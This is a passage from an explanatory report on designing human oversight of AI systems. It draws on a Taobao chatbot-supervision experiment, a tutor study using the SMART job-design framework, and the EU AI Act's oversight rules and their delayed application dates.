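Alibaba assigned each supervised chat to a particular worker. That makes one person clearly responsible, but if that person is busy, the customer waits even if another worker is free. If ten workers shared one queue and were each busy 80% of the time, customers would wait only about a minute on average. Sharing a queue would probably lose little useful knowledge of the chatbot's conversations, since workers had little time to follow them anyway.

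In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that supervising the chatbot had no clear effect on the number of chats workers had open at once, which stayed at about three. The experiment therefore tested whether AI could take over part of a normal load, not how many chats a supervisor could handle if the company increased the load.

An overseer who reviews cases after the fact can skip some of them. The tutors' learning assistant had 2,493 interactions with students during the study, far more than eight people could have followed live. At the required minimum of five conversations a week each, the tutors would have read about 480 in 12 weeks, or roughly a fifth. The time each case needs depends on what the overseer has to decide. EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

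### Measures of success

The error formula suits breast screening, where the important results are cancers caught and healthy women recalled. In a packing area, the company should measure the total cost of time and materials, because a high rate of compliance may just mean packers are struggling with boxes that are too small. For robots, a useful measure is the minutes people spend helping them per 1,000 items.

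Customer service needs several measures, reported separately for each route a chat can take. On Taobao, ratings fell for chats given to the AI, but the average rating for all chats didn't show this. Repeat contacts alone would not have shown how little customers liked the chats the bot finished.

People easily start to treat a convenient measure as proof. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This saves them from reading a lot of code, but tests can catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. A company makes the same kind of mistake when it counts every customer who doesn't return as satisfied.

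Judging the worker who takes over is harder still, because a low rating may reflect what the chatbot did earlier. It would be fairer to compare each takeover with others in which customers were equally upset at the time of transfer. Alibaba could do this, because Wang and colleagues used a language model to score the negative emotion in customers' messages from 1 to 5 throughout each chat.

Pay should take the same adjustment into account. Alibaba paid workers per chat for AI-eligible chats, whether the chatbot or the worker finished them, and gave a quality bonus only for other chats. As described, this gave workers no direct financial reason to win back an upset customer in an AI-eligible chat. But an unadjusted quality bonus on these chats would have penalised workers for taking over the worst ones.

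None of these figures measures whether the job is exhausting workers. Employers would also need to track sick leave, resignations and survey measures of exhaustion, and compare workers who take over many cases involving angry people with those who take over few.

### Specialised overseers or mixed roles

A company can assign supervision of a chatbot to a specialised team or spread it among workers who also serve customers directly. Wang and colleagues discuss both options but did not compare them experimentally. In their study, every worker who supervised the chatbot also handled other chats, and the control group did no supervising. The supervising workers' higher ratings in their other chats therefore don't show that a mixed role is better than a specialised one.

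Specialists might notice a customer's growing frustration sooner and be more willing to step in, since they would have no other customers to answer. But they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems, and their skills might fade. Wang and colleagues also warn that constantly dealing with customers frustrated by the AI could exhaust the specialists.

In a mixed role, workers keep practising the whole job, and the chatbot leaves them more attention for difficult cases. But they may be busy with somebody else when a supervised chat starts to go wrong. Better monitoring software could help by alerting them sooner.

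The Taobao figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a specialised role would concentrate the strain. Only 5.8% of chats were AI-eligible, and people handled about 40% of the rounds in supervised chats, so takeovers made up about 2.3% of the conversation. That is the work of about seven of the 302 workers. If seven specialists had shared the 972 emotional escalations, each would have received about 139 in 17 days, compared with about three per worker in the experiment. With 14 specialists, to allow time for monitoring, each would still have received about 70.

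Those specialists would also have had plenty of calmer work, because emotional escalations were only about 13% of all takeovers. Most of the rest were requests the chatbot couldn't handle. As chatbots improve and need less technical help, the share of emotional escalations could rise, and a specialised job that was tolerable in 2024 might become much worse.

Rotation is a possible compromise. A worker might supervise for two hours, with no other chats open, and spend the rest of the shift serving customers directly. To test whether rotation helps, Alibaba could randomly assign workers to specialised, mixed and rotating roles, then compare customer outcomes and workers' exhaustion over several months. A 17-day trial would probably be too short to detect fading skills or burnout.

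The choice could also affect pay. Job evaluators score a whole job, so they may overlook takeovers that occupy a few minutes of a mixed shift. The emotional demands of takeovers would be harder for them to ignore in a specialised role.

### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Even an overseer with the right information and authority may stop trying if the job is dull or seems pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies an existing model of job design, SMART, to this problem. SMART stands for five characteristics of good work: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable.

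Twelve people who had marked university work in computer science or psychology took part in workshops. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and some felt useless, bored or frustrated. The participants then designed interfaces they would have preferred.

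| Characteristic | What it means for an overseer | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied work that uses different skills and serves a purpose | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and seeing the results of one's work | Showing how an intervention changes the overall marks |
| Autonomous | Some control over when and how to do the work | Sorting and grouping answers to choose which to check |
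| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load without conflicting duties | Asking the AI to mark again instead of doing it oneself |

Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark because they wanted the interface to make the overseer's role clear. An "accept" button would have encouraged overseers to mark every answer again. This fits Baum and Laux's argument that routine approval isn't in itself oversight.

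The characteristics can conflict. More freedom may leave overseers unsure what their job is, and closer contact with students may make them feel responsible for more than they can manage. Some participants wanted the AI to look and behave like a colleague, and one group chose a dancing penguin. A colleague-like AI might make the job less lonely, but Faas and colleagues warn that it could bias the overseer's judgement.

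The framework fits customer-facing work less well. It treats contact with the people affected as something overseers may lack, whereas a chat worker may have too much contact with angry customers. None of its twelve design considerations deals with anger directed at the overseer. A designer could give chat workers more positive contact by showing them thanks from customers they have helped and sending them some easy chats between difficult ones. The "tolerable" characteristic should also cover emotional load, since three angry chats can be harder to bear than ten calm ones.

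### What helped the tutors

The tutor study put these ideas into practice. During the first eight weeks, the eight tutors reviewed conversations through a basic interface and described its problems. In week 9, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

- **Conversation Filter** let tutors choose which conversations to review by features such as length.
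- **Peer Sharing** let them show a conversation to the other tutors with a comment.
- **Feedback Inbox** gave them comments on their own feedback.
- **Save-For-Later** kept a conversation for another time.
- **Student Messaging** let them write to the student concerned.
- **AI Behaviour Change** used recurring themes in the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less context and give away less in its hints.

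The tutors most valued the filter and Peer Sharing. The filter let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and one tutor said Peer Sharing created "a sense of community". Peer Sharing met an existing need, as some tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. The tutors liked receiving comments on their work but wanted them more often.

Tutors used other features in unexpected ways. One tutor used Save-For-Later to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. Student Messaging did little to help tutors bond with students, because the students were anonymous and couldn't reply, but it gave tutors a more direct way to correct problems.

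In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. But seven rated the task as relational as before or less so, even though they had praised Peer Sharing. The researchers suggest that a little contact made the tutors more aware of what was missing. The study involved only eight people over three weeks and had no comparison group, so the ratings are only a rough guide to the changes' effects.

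The tutors continued to doubt whether their feedback mattered, mainly because of how it was used rather than because of the interface. Their feedback changed the assistant only once, so a tutor who commented on a bad answer couldn't see whether that comment had made a difference. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

More frequent updates would help, as would a note telling tutors which changes came from their comments. But the tutors' comments sometimes contradicted one another because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had seen something as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Faster updates would have passed these inconsistencies on to students. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but that the teaching team or another responsible body has to choose the standard.

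They also point out a risk in designers encouraging tutors to learn from the assistant's answers. Several tutors liked learning this way, and encouraging it could make the work more rewarding. But a tutor who learns how to explain statistics from the assistant may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with the cognitive side of oversight. It applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk and puts the main duty on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate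 and proportionate", which allows for differences between systems.

These are good conditions for correcting errors, but the article doesn't mention emotional strain. It covers how providers design and supply systems, so it would be a stretch to argue that an employer who ignores exhaustion defeats its purpose, even if an exhausted person can't monitor a system properly. Article 26 offers a better basis, because it requires the organisation using a high-risk system to give overseers the necessary support. Whether this includes counselling or a limit on angry takeovers is open to interpretation.

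The EDPS goes further in its guidance, recommending stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours as a basis for effective oversight. But the guidance isn't a legal interpretation of the Act and doesn't create a duty to provide them.

Article 14 wouldn't normally cover the jobs with the most emotional labour, because an ordinary customer service chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Software that evaluates workers' performance is on the list, so the article could apply to a system that scores call-centre staff. The overseer would then be the manager who checks the scores, and the worker who calms the callers would be the person affected.

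The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new starting dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for hiring staff or marking students' work.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

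The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The later date will probably apply to breast-screening software. The regulation also moved machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, to a list of products governed mainly by their own safety laws.

Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
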